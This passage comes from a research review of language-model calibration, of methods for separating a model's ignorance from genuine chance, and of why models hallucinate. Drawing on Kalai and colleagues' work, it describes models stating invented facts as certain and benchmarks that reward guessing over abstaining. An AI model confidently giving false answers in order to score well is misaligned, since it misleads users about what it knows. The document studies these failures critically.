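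Step-by-step reasoning also made models poorly calibrated on mathematics problems, including base models, which became underconfident. The theory allows for this because a model that has to work out an answer cannot predict beforehand what it will be. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on the harder ones.

Underconfidence can arise when the most common answer is almost always right but many individual attempts go wrong. If, on every question, 30 of 50 solutions reach the right answer and the other 20 scatter over different wrong ones, the model's confidence in the most common answer is only 60%, even though that answer is always right. A confidence of 60% would be correct for a single sampled solution.

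Nakkiran and colleagues tested their explanation more directly by checking whether models could predict their own answers. They sampled 50 answers to each GSM8K question and kept only the final value of each. They then added a small set of adjustable parameters to the model and trained it to produce those values, including wrong ones, directly from the question and with the same frequencies. They repeated this for five Qwen2.5 base models and all three styles of answer, giving 15 combinations. Where the adapted model closely matched the original model's distribution of answers, the original was well calibrated. The match was poor for step-by-step reasoning and for the smallest model answering in sentences, and these combinations also had large calibration errors.

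Fifteen data points from one model family and one dataset are limited evidence, especially since most of the poor matches involved reasoning. Still, the test could have contradicted the theory and didn't. It also identified a poorly calibrated small model, which is an exception to the simple rule that all base models are calibrated.

These results count against Ackermann and Emanuilov's view that a low probability shows only a lack of precedent in the training text. On ordinary questions, a base model's distribution of answers gives a good estimate of how often its most common answer is right, even though the model has no separate output for confidence. But a user can get this estimate only by sampling many answers and grouping them, because each of the 15 wrong answers about France might read just as smoothly as the 35 right ones.

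### Confidence in words

Asking the model for a percentage takes much less computation but gives a different quantity. When a training document includes the words "I'm 90% sure", the loss rewards predicting the number its writer chose, which reflects what the writer knew. Even a perfect predictor of such sentences would learn how confident people are, which may be very different from how often the model is right. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) makes this argument, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* similarly suggests that models copy the way people express confidence. The theorem about semantic calibration doesn't cover these written numbers.

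*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a medical example of how the probability of a phrase, the probability of a meaning and a written percentage can differ. One prompt might lead a model to give "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, while a reworded prompt with the same information leads to 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but the total for an urgent case is 0.60 both times. A request for a percentage might instead produce "70%", partly because people like round numbers. In Dixon's experiments on financial text, grouped phrase probabilities were more accurate than the percentages the models wrote. Even the grouped probabilities needed correcting against known cases, and they still depended on the order of the evidence in the prompt.

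Nevertheless, stated confidence can be better than sampled confidence in post-trained models. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared the two in five chat models. To measure sampled confidence, they drew ten answers and took the share that agreed with the most common one. The table gives the calibration errors for GPT-4:

| Question set | Agreement among ten samples | Stated, with one guess | Stated, with four guesses |
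|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

Asking for four possible answers, each with a probability, helped considerably on the two harder sets, but step-by-step reasoning did not. The advantage of stated confidence was less consistent for Llama-2-70B-Chat, and on the science questions Claude 1's stated confidence was worse than its sampled confidence. These models had all been post-trained, which may have worsened their sampled confidence while teaching them to use percentages more sensibly.

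For the six open models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues studied, post-training made stated confidence worse too. The researchers presented each of the four MMLU options in turn as the answer and asked how likely it was to be right. A model that said "100%" every time would have a calibration error of 0.75, since three of the four options are wrong. These are the average errors across the six models:

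| Measure of confidence | Base models | Post-trained models in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The probabilities that the base models assigned to answer letters were accurate, but the percentages they wrote were far off. This is strong evidence that next-token training can teach a model its own uncertainty without teaching it to report it in words. The test is harder than Tian and colleagues' because a model has to reject wrong answers it might never have chosen. That difficulty and the smaller size of most of the models may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

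Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models expressed more confidence in an answer when the chat template presented it as the assistant's own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. The gap was 18 points on average when the models stated percentages, and 27 points when they chose from phrases such as "very low" and "somewhat high". The researchers call this an ownership bias, although they supplied the answers in both cases, including the wrong ones, so the models were responding to a label. Chat markers are a simple form of explicit structure for provenance, since they record who wrote each passage, and here they made calibration worse. Moving the answer into the user's message reduced calibration error with no further training.

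The rewards used in post-training may be one cause of overconfident wording. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work showing that reward models, which stand in for human raters, often prefer confident answers whether or not they are right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for their confidence as a percentage, gave close to the maximum more than 90% of the time. The spread of their token probabilities predicted which answers were right much better than these percentages did. Similarly, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states carry well-calibrated information about accuracy, but in a direction almost perpendicular to the one for stated confidence.

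The best models of early 2026 did better. For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked 15 models to answer each one and give a percentage chance that the answer was right. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and guessing among four options while stating 25% averages 0.1875.

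Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing and stating 25% confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

A low Brier score can reflect accuracy as well as good judgement about confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. Its actual score was better, so its stated confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Some of that separation may have come from recognising the type of question. A quarter of the questions were designed to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The better models tended to state 25% confidence on these, although they guessed right more often than that.

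### What an average can hide

Calibration depends on both the model and the set of questions. Suppose a model is 70% confident in each of its answers on chemistry and local history, but gets 90% of the chemistry questions and only 50% of the history questions right. If there are equal numbers of each, the model is perfectly calibrated overall, even though its confidence is 20 points too low for chemistry and 20 points too high for history. The token-frequency predictor described earlier is the extreme case of this problem.

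Separating the two subjects would lower the model's loss. Nakkiran and colleagues extend their theorem to this case by letting the re-weighting depend on the type of question as well as on confidence. If their conjecture holds, a base model should be calibrated on each type of question that it can easily distinguish from the others. The good calibration measured on each of the four datasets fits this prediction. But the experiments measured calibration on whole datasets, not on topics within them, and a model may not easily recognise the topics it knows least about. The results also cover only the most common answer, so the shares of the less common answers could still be misleading.

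Calibration can fail when questions differ from the training text or involve misconceptions that many writers share, which an accurate text predictor would repeat with confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues would therefore expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, and Tian and colleagues found large calibration errors for GPT-4 on that set. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on the same questions when the model could see the possible answers before choosing. A model may recognise the right answer more easily than it can produce it, so changing the format can change the measured calibration.

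Even for the strongest models, measured calibration depends heavily on the choice of questions. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of very difficult questions, Claude Opus 4.6 had 34% accuracy and a calibration error of 46 percentage points in results from February 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 46% accuracy and an error of 50 points. These two models scored best on ConfidenceBench, and Scale AI, which publishes the exam's leaderboard, also calculates calibration error from stated confidence. Mistakes in the answer key may account for some of the error, because a wrong key makes a correct, confident answer look overconfident. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. Mistakes in two subjects are unlikely to explain errors this large across the whole exam.

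## Comparing models to separate ignorance from chance

Calibration tests can't show whether a 50% prediction comes from ignorance or from chance. Researchers have therefore compared a model's prediction with another model's, or with the same model's prediction after it has seen a candidate answer. Nobody knows the true probabilities for ordinary text, so each of these studies uses a substitute for them, which can lead to wrong conclusions.

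### Two models that are wrong together

Suppose the obscure bridge opened in 1911 and two models must choose between 1911 and 1912. If one model favours 1911 and the other 1912, an observer can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the year. If both put 90% on 1912, both are wrong, but the observer can't tell that from their predictions.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measure these two kinds of error separately. They take a group of models, called an ensemble, and pool its predictions by averaging the log-probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Let $\bar L$ be the models' average loss, $L_{\text{pool}}$ the loss of the pooled prediction and $E$ the entropy of the text. Then

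$$\underbrace{\bar L - E}_{\text{shortfall}} = \underbrace{\bar L - L_{\text{pool}}}_{\text{visible part}} + \underbrace{L_{\text{pool}} - E}_{\text{invisible part}}.$$

The shortfall is the divergence term in the earlier decomposition of the loss, averaged over the models. Its visible part depends only on how much the models disagree, so we can calculate it without knowing the correct answers. Its invisible part is the error that remains after pooling the models' predictions.

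| Case | First model's probability for 1911 (or heads) | Second model's | Shortfall | Visible | Invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, models disagree | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Bridge, both wrong | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Bridge, both unsure | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Fair coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The predictions in the last two rows are identical. Disagreement between models is strong evidence of ignorance, but agreement is weak evidence that the remaining uncertainty is all due to chance.

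### How disagreement changes with size

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made 72 comparisons between public models, using web pages from August 2026 so that few would have appeared in the training data. Some compared models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. Others paired models of similar size from different generations, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.

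Disagreement fell slowly as models grew, roughly in proportion to $N^{-\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $\gamma$ ranged from 0.118 to 0.200 across the public families. At these rates, a model ten times larger would have 24% to 37% less disagreement. The invisible part fell faster, with exponents from 0.24 to 0.33, or 42% to 53% for the same increase in size. Models kept disagreeing longest about the tokens that were hardest to predict, which may explain the slow decline.

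The part of the models' shortfall that ensembles miss shrinks faster than the part they reveal, so the revealed share grows as models grow. It is still small. Extending the fitted curves to a trillion parameters gives a share of 17% to 33% for the public model families, so ensembles would still miss most of the shortfall at that size.

This analysis uses an estimate of the entropy $E$ in place of its true value. The best fit is 0.317 nats per byte of text, and $E$ can't exceed 0.334, the lowest loss any tested model achieved. Across the range of $E$ the researchers consider plausible, the projected shares run from 10% to 42%. If $E$ were zero, the visible share would shrink with model size in every public model family instead of growing. The measurements of disagreement are more reliable because they don't depend on $E$.

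### Why late branches agree too much

Training several large models from scratch is expensive. A cheaper method trains one model part of the way, copies it, and continues training each copy on the remaining data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this with small models that predict text one character at a time. If the copies separate after a fraction $s$ of training, the share of disagreement lost, compared with independently trained models, is about

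$$0.857\, s^{0.445}.$$

Branching a tenth of the way through training loses 31% of the disagreement, and branching halfway loses 63%. The copies share their initial parameters and all their early updates, so they also share the same early mistakes. The later they separate, the more alike their final parameters are. It is unknown why disagreement falls along this particular curve.

Members of a LoRA ensemble share even more, because they all use one fixed trained model and each trains only a small set of added parameters. They disagreed two to four times less than full copies branched from the same point. Penalizing agreement increased disagreement, but mostly by making each member worse. Ensemble members may therefore agree because they are near-copies or disagree because they are poor models.

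### A larger model in place of the truth

Disagreement within an ensemble doesn't show whether any single member represents its own ignorance. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) looked for such a representation by comparing a small model with a much larger one. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one correct continuation, while "Vänern is" has many. A small model may be equally uncertain about both, but a large model that has learned the fact should be certain about the first.

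They ran LLaMA models with 7 and 65 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended. They selected tokens for which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, which is about as uncertain as a uniform choice among four to eight tokens. If the large model's entropy was close to zero, they labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic. If it was also between 2 and 3 bits, they labelled the uncertainty "aleatoric-like". They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the small model's hidden states alone.

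The probe had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for the small model's entropy. Without retraining, it scored 0.79 on code and 0.88 on posts from question-and-answer forums. A probe for the Pythia models was weaker, falling from 0.87 on Wikipedia to 0.67 on code. The task was also easier than it would be in practice because it excluded tokens with intermediate labels. Including them reduced the LLaMA probe's accuracy from 85% to about 75%.

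These were base models, so next-token training had produced the signal without any explicit structure for it. The theory of the loss does not guarantee such a signal. However, the small model's entropy was nearly constant within each test, so the probe could succeed by detecting that a context requires one particular name or date. If a question has a single answer and the model spreads its probability over several, the model does not know the answer, but the probe may detect only that the question has a single answer.

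The labels can also be wrong. If neither model has learned a fact, both make uncertain predictions and the label is "aleatoric-like". If the large model has memorised a passage, it will confidently predict wording that could easily have been different. The label doesn't depend on whether the large model's confident answer is correct. Ahdritz and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by writing questions from a database, asking for the author of a book (one answer) or for a book by an author (many), but they couldn't get the models to respond as intended.

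Ravanbakhsh and colleagues later trained an adapted version of the probe on a harder task, predicting the size of the shortfall at each token. They again used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. At the largest size in each of four public groups, disagreement predicted the shortfall with an $R^2$ of 0.27 to 0.54, while one model's entropy reached 0.10 to 0.27. The probe scored between −1.59 and 0.10, where a negative score is worse than always guessing the average. It was trained on only about 1,500 examples, so the result doesn't overturn the earlier one, but recognising the kind of uncertainty is evidently easier than measuring its amount. For the character-level models, entropy predicted the shortfall better than disagreement at every size. The stand-in may also have favoured some predictions unfairly, because Qwen2.5-72B was the reference for smaller Qwen models and any misconception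 they shared would count as knowledge.

### Showing a model a candidate answer

The theory of paired answers suggests a test that needs no second model. If a model copies a candidate answer from its context, that is a sign it doesn't know the answer. Ahdritz and colleagues first checked that a Transformer can learn to copy only when a question has a fixed answer it doesn't know. They trained one with about 100 million parameters on coded questions whose first digit showed whether the answer was fixed or drawn at random each time. When the model was unsure of a fixed answer, it copied the candidate they showed it, right or wrong, but it ignored candidates for the random questions.

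They then tried the test on LLaMA. For each of the model's most likely next tokens, they built a prompt containing the original text, the candidate token, a marker for the start of a new document, and the original text again. They took a sharp fall in entropy for any candidate as a sign of ignorance. With labels from the 65-billion-parameter model, the test reached an AUROC of 0.68 on the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.56 for that model's ordinary entropy. On Pythia, the test did no better than chance or ordinary entropy.

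In a separate comparison, removing the document marker reduced the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.56. This fits the theory, in which a second answer is informative only if it comes from an independent source. It also shows how easily the prompt's format can change the result.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to whole answers. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025) describes a method in which the model is given the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers added to the prompt. The answers are grouped by meaning, and the mutual information between successive answers is calculated. This is zero for two tosses of a fair coin and 0.693 for the bridge, where a guess determines the next answer.

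This test uses the model's suggestibility as a proxy for its ignorance, which can mislead. A model may copy the candidate answer out of habit, and a model that is certain of a false answer will not be swayed, so it will look knowledgeable. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method's gains come mainly from questions with several correct answers. This is expected, because if every question has a single answer, all the uncertainty is ignorance and there is little to separate.

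Researchers often judge methods for separating ignorance from chance by how well they detect false answers, which doesn't show that the methods separate the two. In *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, Chung, Song and colleagues (2026) changed one kind of uncertainty at a time. They flipped the labels of worked examples in the prompt to add noise, or moved the question away from the examples to add ignorance. In simple artificial tasks, large models' estimates mostly changed for the right kind of uncertainty, but in small models both estimates changed in either case. The test treats these changes as the ground truth, which assumes that each affects only one kind of uncertainty.

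### Models from different developers

A second model is most useful when the first repeats the same wrong answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 50 samples per question from GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions. For 77% of the questions, at least 80% of the samples agreed, but the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those questions.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested whether comparing a model's answers with those of other models could reveal such errors. They used five post-trained models from different developers, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, they measured how similar a model's answers were to one another and to the other models' answers. Adding the disagreement between models raised the AUROC for detecting errors by 0.15 on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. It helped much less on tasks with many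 acceptable answers, and disagreement was a poor guide to errors in summaries. Another language model judged which answers were correct, so its mistakes could distort the scores.

The study calls variation among one model's answers aleatoric (due to chance) and disagreement between models epistemic (due to ignorance). These labels don't match the distinction between chance and ignorance. If five models all guessed at a stranger's birthday, each model's answers would vary in the same way, so the method would class their ignorance as chance.

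*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measures how improbable the first model's answer is under a second model, which doesn't have to write an answer of its own. On MMLU this detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. On TriviaQA it did worse than the first model's own probabilities. Llama-3-8B's probabilities scored 0.89, while the improbability of its answers under Qwen-7B scored 0.77. These tests judged correctness with answer keys, which are a better stand-in for the truth than another model.

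Models sometimes disagree for reasons unrelated to knowledge. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) compared 24 models on multiple-choice questions. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern in their errors was a preference for particular answer letters, and it came largely from one small model.

Agreement between models is harder to interpret because they can share the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes. This seems at odds with the growing visible share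 that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report. However, they measured probabilities on web text, while *Correlated Errors* measured chosen answers to test questions, so the trend on web text may not carry over to answers.

Choosing models from different families offers limited protection. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

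$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the models' error rates on false claims and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. If both error rates are 20%, independent models would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. A correlation of 0.36 raises this to 9.8%, and one of 0.26 to 8.2%. Those were the average correlations within and across families when the researchers read the models' verdicts from hidden states with one type of probe. The measured rates of shared error were 9.8% and 8.9%. With another type of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse.

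Contradictions can expose some of these shared errors without an answer key. The researchers gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, and had them judge each claim separately. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller", their answers are wrong but consistent, so the check misses the error.

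## Why models give false answers instead of abstaining

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn. The different dates suggest that the model was spreading its probability over many dates, which is right for an unknown birthday, but each reply stated a single date as fact.

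Researchers call plausible falsehoods of this kind hallucinations. They arise partly because next-token training does not reward a base model for withholding a guess, and partly because of post-training and the tests developers use to compare models.

### Facts that text mentions only once

Kalai and Vempala study arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as a birthday or what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. Any training text leaves out some of these facts, and new text of the same kind will include some of the missing ones. A model that predicts text well must therefore give some probability to statements that weren't in its training text. Nearly all of those statements are false, and the training text doesn't show which ones are true. When the model generates text, it produces unseen statements about as often as new text would, and most of them are wrong even if the training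 text contains no errors.

The proof assumes that the model is calibrated in a particular sense. If we group statements by the probability that the model generates them, that probability must match their average frequency in real text. A model that never generated an unseen statement would fail this test, because such statements occur in new text.

To estimate how often facts missing from the training data occur, Kalai and Vempala use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. It divides the number of facts that appear exactly once in the data by the total number of mentions. This fraction indicates how often new facts were still turning up.

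Suppose a training text gives the birthdays of 10,000 people and mentions 2,000 of them (20%) only once. If the other 8,000 appear five times each, there are 42,000 mentions and the estimate is 2,000/42,000, or 4.8%. A calibrated base model should invent a birthday in roughly one of every 21 birthday statements it generates.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, base models should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. This holds if birthdays that appear only once make up 20% of all birthday *mentions*. If instead 20% of the *people* have their birthday mentioned only once, the estimated minimum error rate can't exceed 11%, because everyone else's birthday is mentioned at least twice.

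The model may still get the 2,000 people's birthdays right, since it may have memorised them from the single mention. The number of such people gives an estimate of how often the model will have to deal with people the text left out. The 4.8% is an average over a mixture in which well-known people come up most often, whereas for someone the text never mentioned, a guess is wrong 364 times in 365.

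The exact theorem subtracts several allowances from this estimate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that with at least 99% probability

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta,$$

where $s$ is the share of one-off mentions, $m$ is the number of wrong answers per question (364 for a birthday), $N$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ is a measure of miscalibration. With 42,000 mentions, the third term alone is 0.48, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With a thousand times as many people and mentions, it guarantees that a perfectly calibrated model has an error rate of at least 2.0%. The same theorem shows that some calibrated model achieves 4.9% or less.

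The original 2024 bound is weaker for birthdays because, at the same level of certainty, it subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones, which is 300/364, or 0.82. It works better for facts with very many false versions, such as who ate what, where and why. It also assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements have the same expected probability. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without this assumption the error term grows with the size of the corpus, so for a large enough corpus the bound no longer guarantees any errors.

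### Telling valid statements from invalid ones

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* generalises the argument by turning a text generator into a classifier. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. We label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. If $|V|$ is the number of valid statements, then

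$$\text{error rate} \ge 2 \times (\text{share misclassified}) - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

A model that has to state one person's birthday, but has no information about it, gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so we label every date invalid. That label is wrong for the true date, which makes up half the test. The lower bound on the model's error rate is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and its actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

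The classifier view covers errors not caused by missing facts. A model that uses only the previous two words has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "out of", so it gets at least half of such sentences wrong. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it receives text as tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason in steps, spelled the word out and counted correctly. The 2026 paper suggests that invented book and article titles also come from a poor fit between the model and the task, since most real titles appear many times in the training text.

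Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the errors, because the theorem already allows for such examples. If writers decline to answer 40% of the time when asked about an obscure person's birthday, a model that matches the text also declines 40% of the time and invents a date the other 60%. The model has learned how often writers decline, which doesn't depend on whether the model can give the correct date.

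### Are false answers unavoidable?

The lower bound on hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* applies to models that reproduce the distribution of their training text, and developers don't have to keep a model that way. Several writers have argued that false answers are permanent, as the title seems to suggest, but the paper warns against that reading.

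Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer arithmetic problems and the questions in its database, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is right, the program would never state a falsehood, but it would predict text very badly. Its large $\delta$ cancels the bound in the theorem.

*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out that a system can avoid all false answers by declining every question, so what matters is how many questions it can answer with a guarantee of being right. Other theoretical work, which Kalai and colleagues cite, finds a similar trade-off. For broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. These results limit how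 much an error-free system can cover, but they don't require a system to answer when it is unsure.

The 2026 paper concludes that a model which avoids hallucinations should be poorly calibrated, but this applies to how often it generates each statement compared with the training text, not to its confidence. A model could decline every question on which it is 30% confident in its answer, and its confidence would still be calibrated if 30% of those answers were right. Kalai and Vempala cite GPT-4's loss of calibration after post-training as consistent with their theory, but they acknowledge that this calibration, which was measured on multiple-choice questions, differs from the kind in their proof.

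The proofs are therefore not evidence that base models fail to represent their own ignorance. The model that gives every date a probability of 1/365 has the right uncertainty. The false answer appears when sampling picks one date and the reader sees only that date.

### How tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline in such cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because of the tests developers use to choose between models. These tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

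Suppose a model is 30% confident in its best answer. If an error costs $L$ points, the expected score of a guess is $0.3 - 0.7L$, while declining scores zero:

| Penalty for an error | Expected score of the guess | Confidence at which guessing breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.40 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.80 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.00 | 90% |

If a model has a 30% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and a test gives one point for a correct answer and no penalty for a wrong one, guessing every time earns about 30 points and produces about 70 false answers. A model that abstains every time earns nothing and ranks lower. If a wrong answer instead loses $L$ points, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's chance of being correct is above $L/(1+L)$.

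Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score below a helpful-looking answer with factual errors.

They propose stating the penalty for errors in the question, so that a model can adjust to the stakes as students do in an exam. In February 2026, they tested this with four models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. When the questions didn't mention scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71% to 61% and GPT-5 from 49% to 42%. But with a point subtracted for each error, the safeguard raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 43 to 52 points per 100 questions and GPT-5's from 5 to 28. When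 the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty, including zero, where the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

This shows that a developer who looks only at accuracy has a reason to reject a measure that reduces false answers. It doesn't show that benchmarks caused the models to guess, and base models would produce false answers even without benchmarks. Stating the penalty didn't stop the models from guessing, either. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. As the paper acknowledges, users also rarely state a penalty when they ask something, so a model has to estimate the stakes.

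Some evaluations now penalise errors. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes its tests of the model, Anthropic used a net score that subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones.

### Error and abstention rates in 2026

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026 by the independent evaluation company Artificial Analysis, uses the same kind of score. Its questions test factual recall in six areas, including law, health and software engineering. A model scores 100 if it gets everything right, −100 if it gets everything wrong and 0 if it gives equal numbers of right and wrong answers. There is no penalty for declining to answer.

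When Artificial Analysis (2025) published the first results in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67. Its accuracy is 79%, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. The same subtraction works for two leading models on the earlier question set:

| Model | Question set | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly |
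|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Earlier | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Earlier | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Before releasing v1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new set, so the last row probably understates the improvement. Wrong answers have become much less common, but the share of partial answers and refusals has barely changed. These models seem to make fewer errors mainly because they have learned more facts. When Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't answer correctly, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time.

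The last column shows what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest, at 4%, so when they can't answer a question correctly, they rarely give a wrong answer. A model can have a low rate without knowing much, since a program that always printed "I don't know" would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates 1.7 billion parameters, is third, at 8%. On the earlier question set, an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate of all, at 1%. Models this small know few of the answers, so they must be declining almost all the other questions or answering them only in part.

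*KGHaluBench* (2026) defines the hallucination rate differently, as the share of all responses that are wrong. It checks models' descriptions of people, places and other entities against reference descriptions. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.8% of the entities correctly, but Llama's hallucination rate was 30.0% and Gemma's was 58.7%, because Llama abstained on 31.2% of the entities and Gemma on only 2.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-mini each declined to answer about half the questions, which *KGHaluBench* calls too many for a useful assistant.

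Comparing models' error rates is therefore misleading unless the models answer equally often. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) makes this point about methods for teaching abstention, which can appear to improve a model's judgement when they have only made it answer fewer questions.

### Forecasts, where a guess can carry a probability

In forecasting tournaments, people give probabilities rather than choosing between one answer and none, and the organisers score those probabilities once the outcome is known. Under the Brier score, overstating confidence increases the expected penalty. Someone who is 30% confident that an event will happen expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 30% and 0.70 for reporting 100%.

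AI systems do well under these conditions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, their lead was 20 points. Professionals still took the top four places in the individual ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the previous season.

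The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from another benchmark. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this conclusion in *Not So Fast*. It objects to how the benchmark renews its human forecasts and reports that language models haven't matched its forecasters in client work, though the sample is small. It also cites the large leads that professionals used to have on Metaculus, but the 2026 results have weakened that argument.

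The Metaculus result covers only the best bots, whose performance may depend as much on their makers' choices as on the underlying models. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. As on ConfidenceBench, a good score also reflects knowledge of the subject. Still, a system that reported every guess as certain would score badly, and the best bots come close to the professionals. The same technology that makes up birthdays can therefore produce useful probabilities when the task requires them and the scoring rewards them.

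### One model with two error rates

The SimpleQA experiment includes a case that shows how little an error rate reveals about what a model represents. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models, first with the plain questions and then with an added note that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure:

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
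| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

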